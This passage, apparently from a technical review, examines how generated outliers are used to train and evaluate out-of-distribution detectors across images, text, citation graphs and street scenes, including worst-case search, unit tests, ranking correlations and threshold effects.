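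Both outlier sets should contain the same number of images and, where possible, cover a similar number of classes, since diversity can matter more than size. For ImageNet-200, one could take 100,000 photographs from the other 800 ImageNet classes and generate 100,000 images from the same class names, with 125 per class in each set. Repeating the comparison with 25,000 images of each kind would show whether detection still improves as either set grows. This matters because more images are easy to generate, and natural images might have an advantage in small sets that disappears in larger ones.

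The networks trained with outliers should use the same outlier loss, and all the networks, including the one trained without outliers, should use the same detection score. If a method has a loss that works only with generated pairs, like SONA's, the developer should report results with and without it. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the generated images or the new loss caused the improvement. The score matters even without outliers. In Yoon and colleagues' near-OOD results, switching from MSP to energy changed the result of the network trained without them by 0.8 points.

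**Equal tuning.** Using one outlier weight for both kinds of data may be unfair, because the best weight may differ. It is better to try the same weights for each kind, say 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5, and choose the best weight for each using the same validation outliers, which must not come from the test sets. The developer should repeat training with several random seeds for every network, including the natural baseline.

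Neither the natural outliers nor the prompts should include test classes, and both need to be checked for them by meaning, as with Tiny ImageNet. Dream-OOD uses only the names of the known classes, so it has no list of new classes to check. Instead, one can label a random sample of its generated pictures by hand, which also gives an estimate of how many show known classes.

Researchers should report results for near- and far-OOD data separately, with both AUROC and FPR95 for each test set. On ImageNet-200, Dream-OOD did 1.9 points worse than energy on near-OOD data and 1.4 points better on far-OOD data, so a single average would have hidden both differences.

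**Disclosure of outside data.** A report should name the generator's version, its training data, any other pre-trained models and the source of the prompts. Removing the test classes from 5 billion web images is impractical, so developers who use Stable Diffusion can't guarantee that it was not trained on them. But they can measure how much the outside data contributes by adding another natural baseline. For this baseline, they search the generator's training collection for photographs that match the prompts and train on as many of them as there are generated pictures. If the photographs work as well as the generated pictures, most of the benefit probably comes from the web collection. If the generated pictures do better on natural test outliers, generation itself has added something useful, such as SONA's combination of a new object with an ID background.

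## Using generated outliers as the validation or test set

A poor set of training outliers can still be useful, and a later test shows whether it improved the detector. ATOL, for instance, did well on natural outliers even with an untrained generator. If the outliers in the test set are too easy or too hard, however, the final measurement is wrong and no later step corrects it. Validation outliers carry an intermediate risk, because the developer can still discover a badly chosen setting by testing on natural outliers, if any are available.

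How closely generated outliers have to resemble natural ones depends on the claim they are meant to support:

- To show that a detector has a weakness, one failure is enough. The image has to be a real outlier, and something like it has to be able to occur in use.
- To show that one detector is better than another, the generated outliers must put the two in the same order as natural outliers would. The AUROCs themselves can be wrong.
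- To estimate how often a detector will fail, the generated outliers need the same detection scores as natural ones, and each kind of outlier must be as common as it is in use.

The failure rate is by far the most demanding of these. Even a perfect generator would not be enough, because the rate depends on how often each kind of outlier turns up in use, which the developer can't learn from generated pictures. Suppose a detector accepts 2% of unfamiliar scenes and 60% of animals that resemble a known class. If one outlier in ten is such an animal, the detector accepts 7.8% of all outliers. If half of them are, it accepts 31%.

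### Searching for the worst case

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding a detector's weaknesses. The method, Evaluation-via-Generation (EvG), searches a generator's images for the outlier that the detector most confidently accepts as in-distribution.

A generator $g$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image, and the search looks for the $z$ with the lowest detection score $f(g(z))$. The paper uses three generators. One rotates, shifts, scales and shears a natural outlier, and another changes its colours. The third, StyleGAN2, is a GAN trained on a set of natural outliers that makes new images from 64 numbers.

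The detection score usually has many local minima, so a search that only ever moves downhill soon gets stuck. EvG instead draws samples from a distribution that favours low scores:

$$p_f(z) \propto e^{-f(g(z))/T}$$

It does this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. Start from a random $z$.
2. Propose a new point nearby by adding Gaussian noise.
3. Move there if its score is lower. If its score is higher by $d$, move there anyway with probability $e^{-d/T}$.
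4. Repeat for 2,000 steps and keep the image with the lowest score along the way.

With $T$ = 1, as in the experiments, the chain accepts a move that raises the score by 0.7 about half the time. This lets it climb out of one minimum and find a deeper one. (The paper's appendix prints the acceptance rule with the opposite sign, which would favour high scores. This is presumably a misprint.)

The detectors used CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, and the outliers were SVHN house numbers and CelebA celebrity faces. The table compares AUROCs on natural test images with those on the worst cases from 5,000 chains using StyleGAN2.

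| Detector | House numbers, natural | House numbers, worst cases | Faces, natural | Faces, worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 99.8% | 89.3% | 89.0% | 48.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 62.0% | 99.2% | 73.6% |
| ATOM (selected outliers and adversarial training) | 99.6% | 61.6% | 99.8% | 77.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3% | 16.9% | 79.6% | 4.6% |
| SSD (distance in features learned without labels) | 98.9% | 47.9% | 78.0% | 28.8% |

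On natural house numbers, all five detectors are within one point of each other. The worst cases separate them by more than 70 points.

The paper also reports where the lowest-scoring outlier ranks among the 10,000 ID test images. When CSI was tested on generated house numbers, this outlier scored higher than 6,866 ID images on average. A threshold that flags it would therefore also flag the remaining 31% of ID images. With outlier exposure, such a threshold would flag 82% of ID images, and with the Mahalanobis detector, nearly all of them.

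Simple changes to natural outliers also revealed weaknesses. GOOD, a detector trained to withstand tiny changes to pixel values, fell from 94.3% to 56.5% when the search could rotate, shift, scale and shear the house numbers. The Mahalanobis detector fell from 99.3% to 48.4% under colour changes, and it accepted pink and cyan images with high confidence. CSI still reached 94.0% and 99.2% in these two tests, probably because its training uses similar transformations.

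Some failures form a pattern that a developer can test for in natural data. SSD, for example, repeatedly accepted generated faces of blond white women. CelebA's photographs have labels for hair colour, so it would be easy to check whether SSD also accepts real photographs of this kind.

EvG can extend a natural test set but still needs one to start from, because its StyleGAN2 learned from natural outliers. Its search sometimes reached parts of the GAN's latent space that produce noise-like images, which did not happen in ordinary sampling. Yoon, Choi and colleagues kept these images because they clearly don't belong to CIFAR-10, so part of the drop in AUROC may come from noise rather than unusual faces or digits.

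#### Why the worst case is not a failure rate

Suppose that a detector wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of a generator's images. If each search looked at 2,000 random images and kept the one with the lowest score, it would find an accepted image with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 86\%$$

About 86% of the collected images would then be failures, although the detector fails on only 0.1% of what the generator produces. The steps of a real chain are not independent, so they vary less than random images, but the chain is also designed to move towards low scores. In both cases, a longer search makes the result look worse while the detector stays the same, so the result can't be a failure rate.

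The worst cases also can't serve as a common test set. Outlier exposure and CSI each detected most of the images that the other had missed, so a test set built by searching against one of them would put that one at a disadvantage. A fair comparison requires repeating the search against each detector with the same number of steps.

### Unit tests for simple failures

Simple artificial images can reveal a detector's weaknesses without a generative model. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, added 17 "unit tests" made of such images to the hand-checked photographs of NINCO. Any good detector should flag these images, which include plain black or white pictures. Each test has 400 images with the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet files. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%.

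The table shows the share of images accepted in four of the tests. "Pre-trained" means the classifier was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

| Classifier and score | Black | White | Grey | Monochrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt pre-trained, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |
| ViT pre-trained, ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% |
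| ViT pre-trained, Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Natural test sets would not have revealed these failures, and they sometimes give the opposite result. The Mahalanobis distance, a variant called the relative Mahalanobis distance, and ViM each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. Yet the relative Mahalanobis distance was one of the few scores that beat MSP fairly consistently on NINCO's photographs. CLIP without further training did well on the unit tests but poorly on the photographs.

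A black image is a realistic input, since a covered lens or a broken camera can produce one. Tests need to be quite specific to find failures on such inputs. The pre-trained ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis distance passed the monochrome test but accepted every black image as in-distribution.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests instead of the average error. A detector that accepts every black image but makes no errors on the other 16 tests would have an average error of only 5.9%, which looks harmless. The tests also don't measure how often cameras fail, so they can't be combined with the NINCO result into an overall failure rate.

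### Choosing outliers by the kind of shift

Mukhoti and colleagues object that the usual pairs of ID and OOD sets are arbitrary. They propose to decide first how the outliers should differ from the ID data and then generate outliers that differ in this way. For near-OOD images, their generator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big] + \lambda_p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, G(z))\big] - \lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MI}(G(z))\big]$$

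The first term is the usual GAN loss. LPIPS measures how different two images look, using the features of a pre-trained network, so the second term keeps the generated images visually close to the ID data. MI, the mutual information, stands for a difference in meaning. It measures how strongly several classifiers disagree about an image:

$$\mathrm{MI}(x) = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}(x)\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}(x)\big)$$

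Here $H$ is the entropy and $p^{(m)}$ is the prediction of classifier $m$. If one classifier gives horse a probability of 100% and another gives deer 100%, MI is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If both give horse and deer 50% each, MI is zero because their predictions match, even though the image is ambiguous. After training, Mukhoti and colleagues keep only images with MI in a middle range, from 0.4 to 0.8 for ImageNet.

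The generated ImageNet outliers contain oddly arranged patches of known classes, and people can't recognise an object in them. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter as long as the images look similar to the ID data and differ in meaning. Their argument is reasonable for comparing detectors, provided the detectors rank the same way on natural outliers. It gives less support to claims that a detector has a weakness that matters in practice, because cameras will rarely record such images.

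Selecting images by MI could also favour some detectors. One detector in the comparison flags images for which the averaged prediction of five networks has a high entropy. MI is part of that entropy, so every selected image has an entropy of at least 0.4 for the classifiers used in the selection, and probably a fairly high one for similar classifiers. The five-network detector came first on the generated images, but it also came first on all the natural sets, so the bias didn't change the result here. It might when two detectors are closer in performance.

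Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) show in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* that the kind of shift can decide which detector performs best. They fitted statistical models to the normal data in 19 numerical tabular data sets and generated three kinds of outlier. Some came from a uniform distribution over the whole range of values, some lay just outside a cluster, and the rest had ordinary values in every column but in unusual combinations.

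The detectors ranked similarly on uniform outliers and on real ones. The local outlier factor with five neighbours, which compares each point with its immediate surroundings, came last on uniform outliers but first on the other two kinds of generated outliers. Yet the uniform outliers imitated the real ones poorly. Realistic outliers are therefore neither necessary nor enough for a correct ranking, so the ranking has to be tested separately.

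### The ranking test

The test ranks the same detectors on natural and on generated outliers and measures how well the two orders agree. Suppose that there are five detectors with the following (invented) ranks:

| Detector | Rank on natural data | Rank on generated data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

Kendall's τ counts pairs of detectors. Of the ten pairs, eight have the same order on both sets and two (A and B, D and E) have changed places, so

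$$\tau = \frac{8-2}{10} = 0.6$$

Spearman's correlation uses the differences $d$ between the two ranks of each detector, here 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 4}{5\times 24} = 0.8$$

Both describe the same result, so a report should name the one it uses. Five detectors are also too few to rule out chance agreement. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 have a τ of at least 0.6, so a random ranking would reach that value 12% of the time. With ten detectors, the chance falls to 0.8%.

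Neither number reflects the size of the gaps between detectors. If A and B have natural AUROCs of 90.2% and 90.1%, choosing B because of the generated data makes almost no difference, but if they have 92% and 84%, it is a serious mistake. It therefore helps to report the natural AUROCs of both the detector that scores best on the generated set and the one that scores best on natural data.

#### Natural sets disagree too

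Detector rankings often differ between natural sets too, so a τ of 0.6 may not be as low as it seems. *No True State-of-the-Art?* compared detectors on 16 pairs of natural ID and OOD sets. The Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 pairs and a lower one on the other four. When the classifiers were trained on 10% of the ID data, the Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC on three pairs.

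Two toy examples in the paper show how this happens. When the outliers lay far from both the ID data and the boundary between the classes, a distance score got 100% and MSP got 0%. When they lay close to the boundary, near a few stray ID points, MSP got 100% and the distance score got 32.5%.

Detectors can rank in opposite orders on near- and far-OOD sets. On ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues measured near-OOD AUROCs of 83.69% for MSP with a rescaled softmax, 82.50% for energy and 81.87% for ReAct. On the far-OOD sets, the order was reversed, with ReAct at 92.31%, energy at 90.86% and the rescaled MSP at 90.82%, although the gap between energy and MSP is smaller than the variation between training runs.

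The best detector also depends on the classifier. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that on convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes worked best for near outliers, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive for farther ones. Other scores worked best on fine-tuned vision transformers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that no detector was best for all 56.

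The benchmark for a generated set is therefore how well natural sets agree with each other, which varies widely. The table gives Spearman correlations calculated from the published results of three studies.

| Artificial outliers | Detectors | Natural against natural | Artificial against natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvG's worst cases from StyleGAN2 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.81 and 0.88 with the set the GAN learned from; 0.52 and 0.20 with the other |
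| Hand-made images in an industrial benchmark | 22 | 0.76 to 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Near-OOD images of Mukhoti and colleagues | 5 or 6 per classifier | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A correlation of 0.8 would be excellent in the first study but poor in the third. EvG's worst cases reproduce much of the ranking for the outliers the GAN was trained on, but they don't predict it well for other outliers. For instance, results on the generated house numbers have a correlation of 0.52 with results on the natural faces.

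In the last row, the generated images put the scores in the same order as all four natural sets do, for each of six ImageNet classifiers. This perfect agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the natural sets also agree perfectly with each other, so any one of them would have given the same order. The natural sets do disagree about how the six classifiers rank when the score is held fixed. With MSP as the score, ViT-L/32 ranks above ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-O and Textures but below it on Species and OpenImage-O. ViT-L/32 also ranks higher on the generated set, but there is no evidence that this order is the better one. All four natural sets also contain images of known classes, which may affect the comparison.

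The generated images did not reproduce the detectors' scores on natural images. With ViT-B/16, the five-network detector scored 88.12% on the generated images and between 75.6% and 98.3% on the natural ones. One could use these results to choose between detectors, but not to estimate how often a detector will fail.

#### What a high correlation can hide

The industrial benchmark in the second row comes from *ICONIC-444* by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), who photographed more than three million objects, mostly food, in a sorting machine. The natural outliers are other foods (near), non-food objects such as glass (far) and images from public data sets (extreme). The 25 kinds of artificial outlier imitate camera failures, corrupted data and transmission errors.

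Detector results on the artificial outliers correlate with those on each natural set about as well as results on the natural sets correlate with each other. The Gram-matrix detector is also the best on all of them. But if a developer can't use it, perhaps because it is too slow, the next best on the artificial images is ATS, with an FPR95 of 13.07%. ATS adjusts the softmax temperature for each input. On other foods, it comes 18th out of 22 with an FPR95 of 66.27%, more than 22 points worse than the nearest-neighbour distance (43.75%), even though the correlation over all detectors is 0.80.

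The ranking also depends on the threshold. On the near outliers, the OpenMax detector ranks third when detectors accept 95% of ID images, but 13th when they accept 99%, which Krumpl and colleagues consider more realistic for sorting food. A test that ranks detectors should use the metric that will matter in practice.

#### A missing experiment

No study seems to have compared detector rankings on diffusion-generated and natural outliers of the same classes. The GAN images of Mukhoti and colleagues show no recognisable class, and BROAD's generated images show known classes, so neither provides this comparison.

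The experiment would not be difficult. NINCO has 64 classes with about 92 photographs each. One could generate the same number of pictures for each class, remove any that contain known objects, and rank at least ten detectors on both sets. Photographs of the same classes from a second source would provide the natural benchmark. Ranking the detectors again with generated ID images in place of real ones would help show whether a disagreement comes from traces the generator leaves in its images. Until someone does this, no direct evidence supports using diffusion-generated test sets to rank detectors.

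### Settings and thresholds chosen on easy outliers

The detection threshold is particularly sensitive to the choice of validation outliers. Suppose that detection scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that their means are 0 for ID images, 4 for generated outliers and 1.5 for natural outliers. To make both error rates equal on the validation data, a developer sets the threshold at 2, halfway between the ID and generated means. The detector then flags 2.3% of ID images and misses 2.3% of generated outliers, but it misses 69% of natural outliers.

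With natural validation outliers, the threshold would have been 0.75 and both error rates would have been 23%, which is high but accurate. If generation instead lowered the outliers' mean score to 0.5, the threshold would be 0.25 and the detector would flag 40% of ID images. Setting the threshold on ID data alone avoids both problems, because it fixes the share of flagged ID images in advance. The developer still doesn't know how many natural outliers the detector will miss, but doesn't have a misleading estimate either.

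Easy outliers cause a different problem when choosing settings. If every candidate setting has a validation AUROC of about 99.9%, the choice depends on chance, or on which setting responds most strongly to the generator's trace. The risk is especially high for some versions of the Mahalanobis detector, which compute a distance at several layers of the network and use validation outliers to weight the layers. With generated outliers, the weights could favour the layers where the trace is most visible. In BROAD, the all-layer version responded strongly to Stable Diffusion's pictures of known classes, so the trace may be strong.

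There is little direct evidence of how much this matters. In the EvG experiments, the Mahalanobis detector used 1,000 SVHN images to set its layer weights and reached 99.3% on SVHN but only 79.6% on faces. SSD, which used no outliers for tuning, fell slightly further, from 98.9% to 78.0%. The Mahalanobis detector's drop may therefore be due to faces being harder for this type of score, rather than to tuning on one kind of outlier.

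A developer can check a setting by choosing it again with outliers from a second generator and with harder outliers. If the best value stays the same, the validation outliers are probably good enough for that setting. If it changes, it is worth collecting a few natural classes to use only for validation. Krumpl and colleagues, for example, reserved six of their non-food classes for tuning, although these are far outliers and may not suit a detector meant for near ones.

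Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose a way to choose a detector for a classifier without using any outliers for that classifier. They measure eight geometric properties of the classifier's features and weights, such as how tightly the images of each class cluster around their mean. A model fitted to other classifiers, for which natural outlier results exist, then uses these properties to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors. When they fitted this model to one network architecture and applied it to another, the performance gap between the best detector on each shortlist and the best possible detector was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap from always using the strongest single detector. The developer still has to pick a detector from the shortlist.

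## Text and street scenes

Generated outliers for text classifiers and street-scene detectors contain different shortcuts than fully generated images do. Text from language models has recognisable stylistic patterns instead of the traces left by an image decoder. When a street photograph is edited to add an object, most pixels still come from the camera, so any decoder traces should lie near that object.

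### Cues in generated text

*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, found that human and generated text were clearly separable for every language model in its main experiment. A detector trained on one model's text tended to work better on another's when the two models' texts were hard to tell apart. Switching to a second language model is therefore a useful check only if its text differs from the first model's.

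In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write training outliers for text classifiers. The samples they printed next to natural outliers show five kinds of cue.

| Cue | Natural outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Film reviews include fragments of two to four words | Reviews consist of whole sentences |
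| Register | Unusual descriptions, such as "oozing, chilling and heart-warming" | Plain praise or complaint |
| Formatting | Reviews are in lower case, with a space before the full stop | Ordinary capitals and punctuation |
| Stock phrases | Answers about drugs and weapons share no sentence | Two of five answers contain the same warning, word for word |
| Repeated topics | Three maths problems ask three different things | Two of three ask how long two people need to finish a job together |

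These are only a few examples, so they don't show how common each cue is. A developer can measure some of the cues by training a small classifier only on length, capital letters and punctuation, much as the smoothness score tests images for resizing faults. If the classifier separates the generated outliers from the ID text, the two sets need the same formatting and similar lengths. Register is harder to fix because changing it means rewriting the text.

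### Easy cues in natural text

Natural text can have the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia articles as auxiliary outliers for three text classifiers. Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC from 82.7% to 97.7% for newsgroup posts, from 82.1% to 99.3% for questions, and from 61.6% to 89.3% for film reviews. Using unprocessed text as outliers produced weaker detectors, probably because of its easy cues, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how much weaker.

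For their experiment with a character-level language model, for example, they converted the Wikipedia text to lower case and removed every character that never occurred in the ID text. Otherwise, a single unusual character could have identified a passage as an outlier, whatever it was about.

For film reviews, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg raised the AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%. Auxiliary text therefore doesn't have to resemble the test outliers closely. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't try generated text, because the GANs they used couldn't produce it reliably.

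### Outliers from a prompt

Abbas and colleagues generated their outliers with Llama 3 70B Instruct. For far-OOD text, which comes from a different domain, they first had the model write ten questions, for example about mathematics, and then gave it some of these as examples for writing new questions with answers. For near-OOD text, they used one stage, with a prompt that contained examples of ID text and asked for something related, such as film reviews modelled on public comments. A filter then removed invalid, repetitive, very long and very short texts.

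They trained two kinds of detector. The two-way detector takes the features $\phi(x)$ of a language model and computes the probability that a text is OOD:

$$p_{\text{OOD}}(x) = \sigma\big(w^\top \phi(x)\big)$$

Here $w$ is a list of learned weights and σ is the logistic function. A separate classifier assigns the ordinary labels, so adding the detector can't change them. The three-way detector both assigns labels and detects OOD inputs by choosing among "positive", "negative" and "neutral", where "neutral" means OOD.

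The main experiments use two ID data sets and a three-way detector based on Llama 2 13B. Civil Comments contains readers' comments from news sites, labelled toxic or non-toxic. The part of BeaverTails used as ID data contains questions and answers that are either safe or about non-violent unethical behaviour, such as cheating. The table compares generated training outliers with original ones, which come from the same data set as the test outliers. It also gives the best of four detection scores that need no outliers. All figures are FPR95, so lower is better.

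| ID data | Test outliers | No outliers | Original | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Maths problems (far) | 96.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Civil Comments | Python problems (far) | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Civil Comments | Film reviews (near) | 61.89% | 0.06% | 10.16% |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen, statements about minorities (near) | 83.83% | 4.79% | 12.66% |
| BeaverTails | Maths problems (far) | 24.49% | 0.23% | 0.00% |
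| BeaverTails | Python problems (far) | 34.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons (near) | 89.71% | 22.00% | 55.78% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech (near) | 91.67% | 50.56% | 66.38% |

In the ninth pair, the ID data are chat answers and the outliers are maths and code answers. A two-way detector sits on top of a frozen reward model, which scores answers by human preference. The detector classified 94.80% of answers correctly when trained with generated outliers and 95.20% when trained with original ones.

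Generated outliers worked as well as original ones on all the far pairs. The only difference was 0.23 points on BeaverTails, or three of 1,319 maths problems. On the near pairs, generated outliers were much better than none but always worse than original ones. The detector's design mattered less. With two-way detectors, FPR95 was 8.13% on film reviews and 14.47% on ToxiGen. With three-way detectors and outliers written by the smaller Llama 3 8B, it was 13.62% and 18.82% respectively.

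The three-way detector can also get worse at classifying the known classes. On the BeaverTails pair with sexual content, drugs and weapons, its accuracy on those classes fell from 83.54% without outliers to 73.52% with original outliers and 68.91% with generated ones.

#### How much the prompts reveal

The detectors trained on generated text were given no original outliers, but the prompts used to generate that text closely described the test sets. For the maths problems, Abbas and colleagues asked for word problems with step-by-step solutions and the final answer after "####", the format of GSM8K, the test set. For BeaverTails, they named the harm categories that they tested. A developer who doesn't know what outliers to expect couldn't write such prompts.

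A detector could get a perfect result on natural outliers by learning the answer marker "####", because it appears in both the generated and the natural maths answers. An image generator's trace wouldn't help in this way, since photographs lack it. The marker probably isn't the only useful cue, as maths problems are easy to tell from questions about cheating without it.

Another experiment provides better evidence that the detectors can generalise. A detector trained on generated maths problems and generated statements about minorities had an FPR95 of 0% on Python problems, which it had never seen. This is still a far-OOD test. Abbas and colleagues don't report a similar test in which the near-OOD topic was missing from the prompts.

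#### What the original data can hide

The detectors trained on original outliers have an even greater advantage, because their training and test outliers come from the same source. For film reviews, both sets share the lower-case text and unusual spacing. The near-perfect 0.06% may be largely due to that formatting. If so, we can learn little about content from the gap to 10.16%. Abbas and colleagues call training on original outliers an ideal setting, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A more useful comparison would add a detector trained on unrelated natural text, such as the Wikipedia sentences of Hendrycks and colleagues.

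A language model wrote the statements in ToxiGen, so they aren't natural outliers, and a detector could separate them from the human comments in Civil Comments just by recognising machine-written text. The statements are also labelled toxic or harmless, so each belongs to one of a toxicity classifier's existing classes. By the class-based definition used for images, they would be in-distribution data with a changed style or topic.

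The errors on ToxiGen fit this view. Of 86 statements counted as errors because the detector labelled them toxic instead of OOD, 77 were in fact toxic. Flagging such texts as OOD may still be useful if the classifier often misclassifies them, but this is a different goal from finding texts that have no correct label.

The BeaverTails near pairs are probably the most informative about style, because the ID text and the natural outliers come from the same collection. A detector that learns Llama 3's style from the training outliers can't use it to recognise these test outliers. Generated data did worst on these pairs, as expected if style had become a shortcut. But the prompts may also have covered too few topics, and the categories overlap. Even with original training outliers, the detector accepted half of the texts about discrimination and hate speech.

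Abbas and colleagues report no generated ID control, so we can't tell these explanations apart. A developer could easily produce one by changing their prompts to ask Llama 3 for new public comments instead of film reviews, with the same examples and filter, and then compare the scores of the generated comments with those of real ones. If the detector labels many of the generated comments OOD, it is responding to their style. Having the model paraphrase real comments would control the content more tightly, though the paraphrases may preserve some of the human style.

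### Generated papers in a citation graph

*Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested generated outliers in graphs whose nodes are texts. Three of the four graphs link scientific papers by citations, and the fourth, Wiki-CS, links Wikipedia articles by hyperlinks. Some topics are in-distribution classes, and the detector has to flag nodes on the other topics.

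GPT-4o-mini was given the name of each OOD topic and asked for ten titles and abstracts. The table compares three versions of the GNNSafe detector, which computes an energy score from each node's text and links. The last column shows GNNSafe++, a version trained with real outlier nodes.

| Graph | AUROC, no outliers | AUROC, generated | AUROC, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.73% | 92.21% | 93.71% |
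| Citeseer | 76.54% | 79.56% | 81.80% |
| Pubmed | 59.54% | 79.08% | 88.52% |
| Wiki-CS | 89.15% | 90.02% | 90.48% |

Generated nodes gave between half and two thirds of the improvement that real ones gave. On Pubmed, two generated papers raised AUROC to 66.92%, and twenty raised it to 80.43%.

This is a good result for so little text, but the method relied on information that would often be missing in practice. It used the names of the test topics, and Xu and colleagues used real OOD nodes to choose the weight of the outlier loss. They also seem to have added the generated papers without citation links. The network averages each paper's features with those of its neighbours, so a paper without links could stand out for that reason. Adding unlinked generated papers on ID topics would test this.

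They report better results for a second method, which reaches an AUROC of 89.85% on Pubmed. In that method, the language model only picks out likely outliers among real, unlabelled nodes, so the results aren't evidence for using generated data.

### Painting objects into street scenes

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and assigns it a class. If it has learned only cars, pedestrians and other road users, it may draw no box around a sheep. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) address this in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* with SynOE-OD, a method that paints unusual objects into street photographs and trains the detector to find them as one extra class.

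1. **Choose the objects.** ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual in a street, which gives a vocabulary of 90 classes, about two thirds of them animals.
2. **Choose a place.** The method selects either a known object to replace or an empty patch of road.
3. **Paint.** Stable Diffusion receives a crop around this place and the name of a random object, and the result goes back into the photograph.
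4. **Check.** Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects by name, looks for the new object and draws a tighter box around it.

The resulting training set has 10,702 photographs with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 generated ones. The test sets contain real obstacles. The metric is average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, and the figures below are averages over required overlaps from 50% to 95%.

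Training with generated objects raised the average precision of DINO-DETR, a detector that recognises only its trained classes, from 12.0% to 48.7% on the RoadObstacle test set. VOS, which generates outliers in feature space, reached only 1.4%. VOS teaches a detector to classify boxes it has already drawn, which doesn't help when the detector draws no box around the obstacle. Ilyas and colleagues didn't train a detector on natural outliers, so their results show that generated objects are useful but not whether they can replace natural ones.

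#### Overlapping classes and the number of outliers

Of the 90 classes, 20 also occur in the test sets. To see how much this overlap helped, Ilyas and colleagues removed these 20 classes and trained again. For comparison, they also removed 20 classes that don't occur in the test sets. The table gives average precision for DINO-DETR with a ResNet-50.

| Vocabulary | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
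|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 classes | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| Without 20 overlapping classes | 47.2% | 25.8% | 30.5% |
| Without 20 other classes | 48.3% | 25.9% | 31.5% |

Removing the overlapping classes lowered scores by at most 1.5 points, though not for every detector. Grounding DINO itself, when fine-tuned, lost 3.6 points on LostAndFound without the overlapping classes and 4.1 points without the other 20 classes. Since the second loss is at least as large, overlap is unlikely to be the cause. A smaller vocabulary or differences between training runs could explain both losses.

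The test is also weaker than it sounds because, although eleven of the removed classes are animals, about 50 kinds of animal remained in the vocabulary. A detector trained on painted goats probably needs to learn little more to detect real sheep. Removing all the animals and testing on animals would be a stronger test.

A second experiment varied the share of the edited photographs kept in training, using the original photographs for the rest.

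| Average precision on | None kept | 25% kept | 50% kept | 70% kept | All kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 12.0% | 46.4% | 48.2% | 48.1% | 48.7% |
| RoadAnomaly | 2.4% | 26.1% | 26.2% | 25.5% | 26.0% |
| LostAndFound | 5.2% | 29.9% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 32.2% |
| Known classes | 40.4% | 40.0% | 39.9% | 39.2% | 38.7% |

Training with a quarter of the edited photographs gave most of the benefit and lowered the score on known classes by only 0.4 points. Using all of them added another 2.3 points on both RoadObstacle and LostAndFound but nothing on RoadAnomaly, and lowered the known-class score by a further 1.3 points. Part of this drop comes from painting over known objects, which leaves fewer of them to learn from. Scores for bicycles and trailers, which are rare and often replaced, fell by more than three points each.

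#### Failed edits

When Stable Diffusion is prompted to replace a car with something else, such as a penguin, it sometimes generates another car. This happened to 1,307 of the 9,952 cars selected for replacement. Ilyas and colleagues restore the original pixels in these places and keep the label "car". Otherwise, the detector would be trained to treat some cars as outliers. Average precision for cars was 51.0% without this step and 54.7% with it.

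Correct bounding boxes matter even more. Average precision on RoadObstacle was 46.9% when the detector was trained with tight boxes around the new objects, but 1.3% when it was trained with the boxes of the objects they replaced. A penguin painted in place of a car fills only part of the car's box, so the detector learns to draw boxes that are far too large.

#### Could the edit still mark the object?

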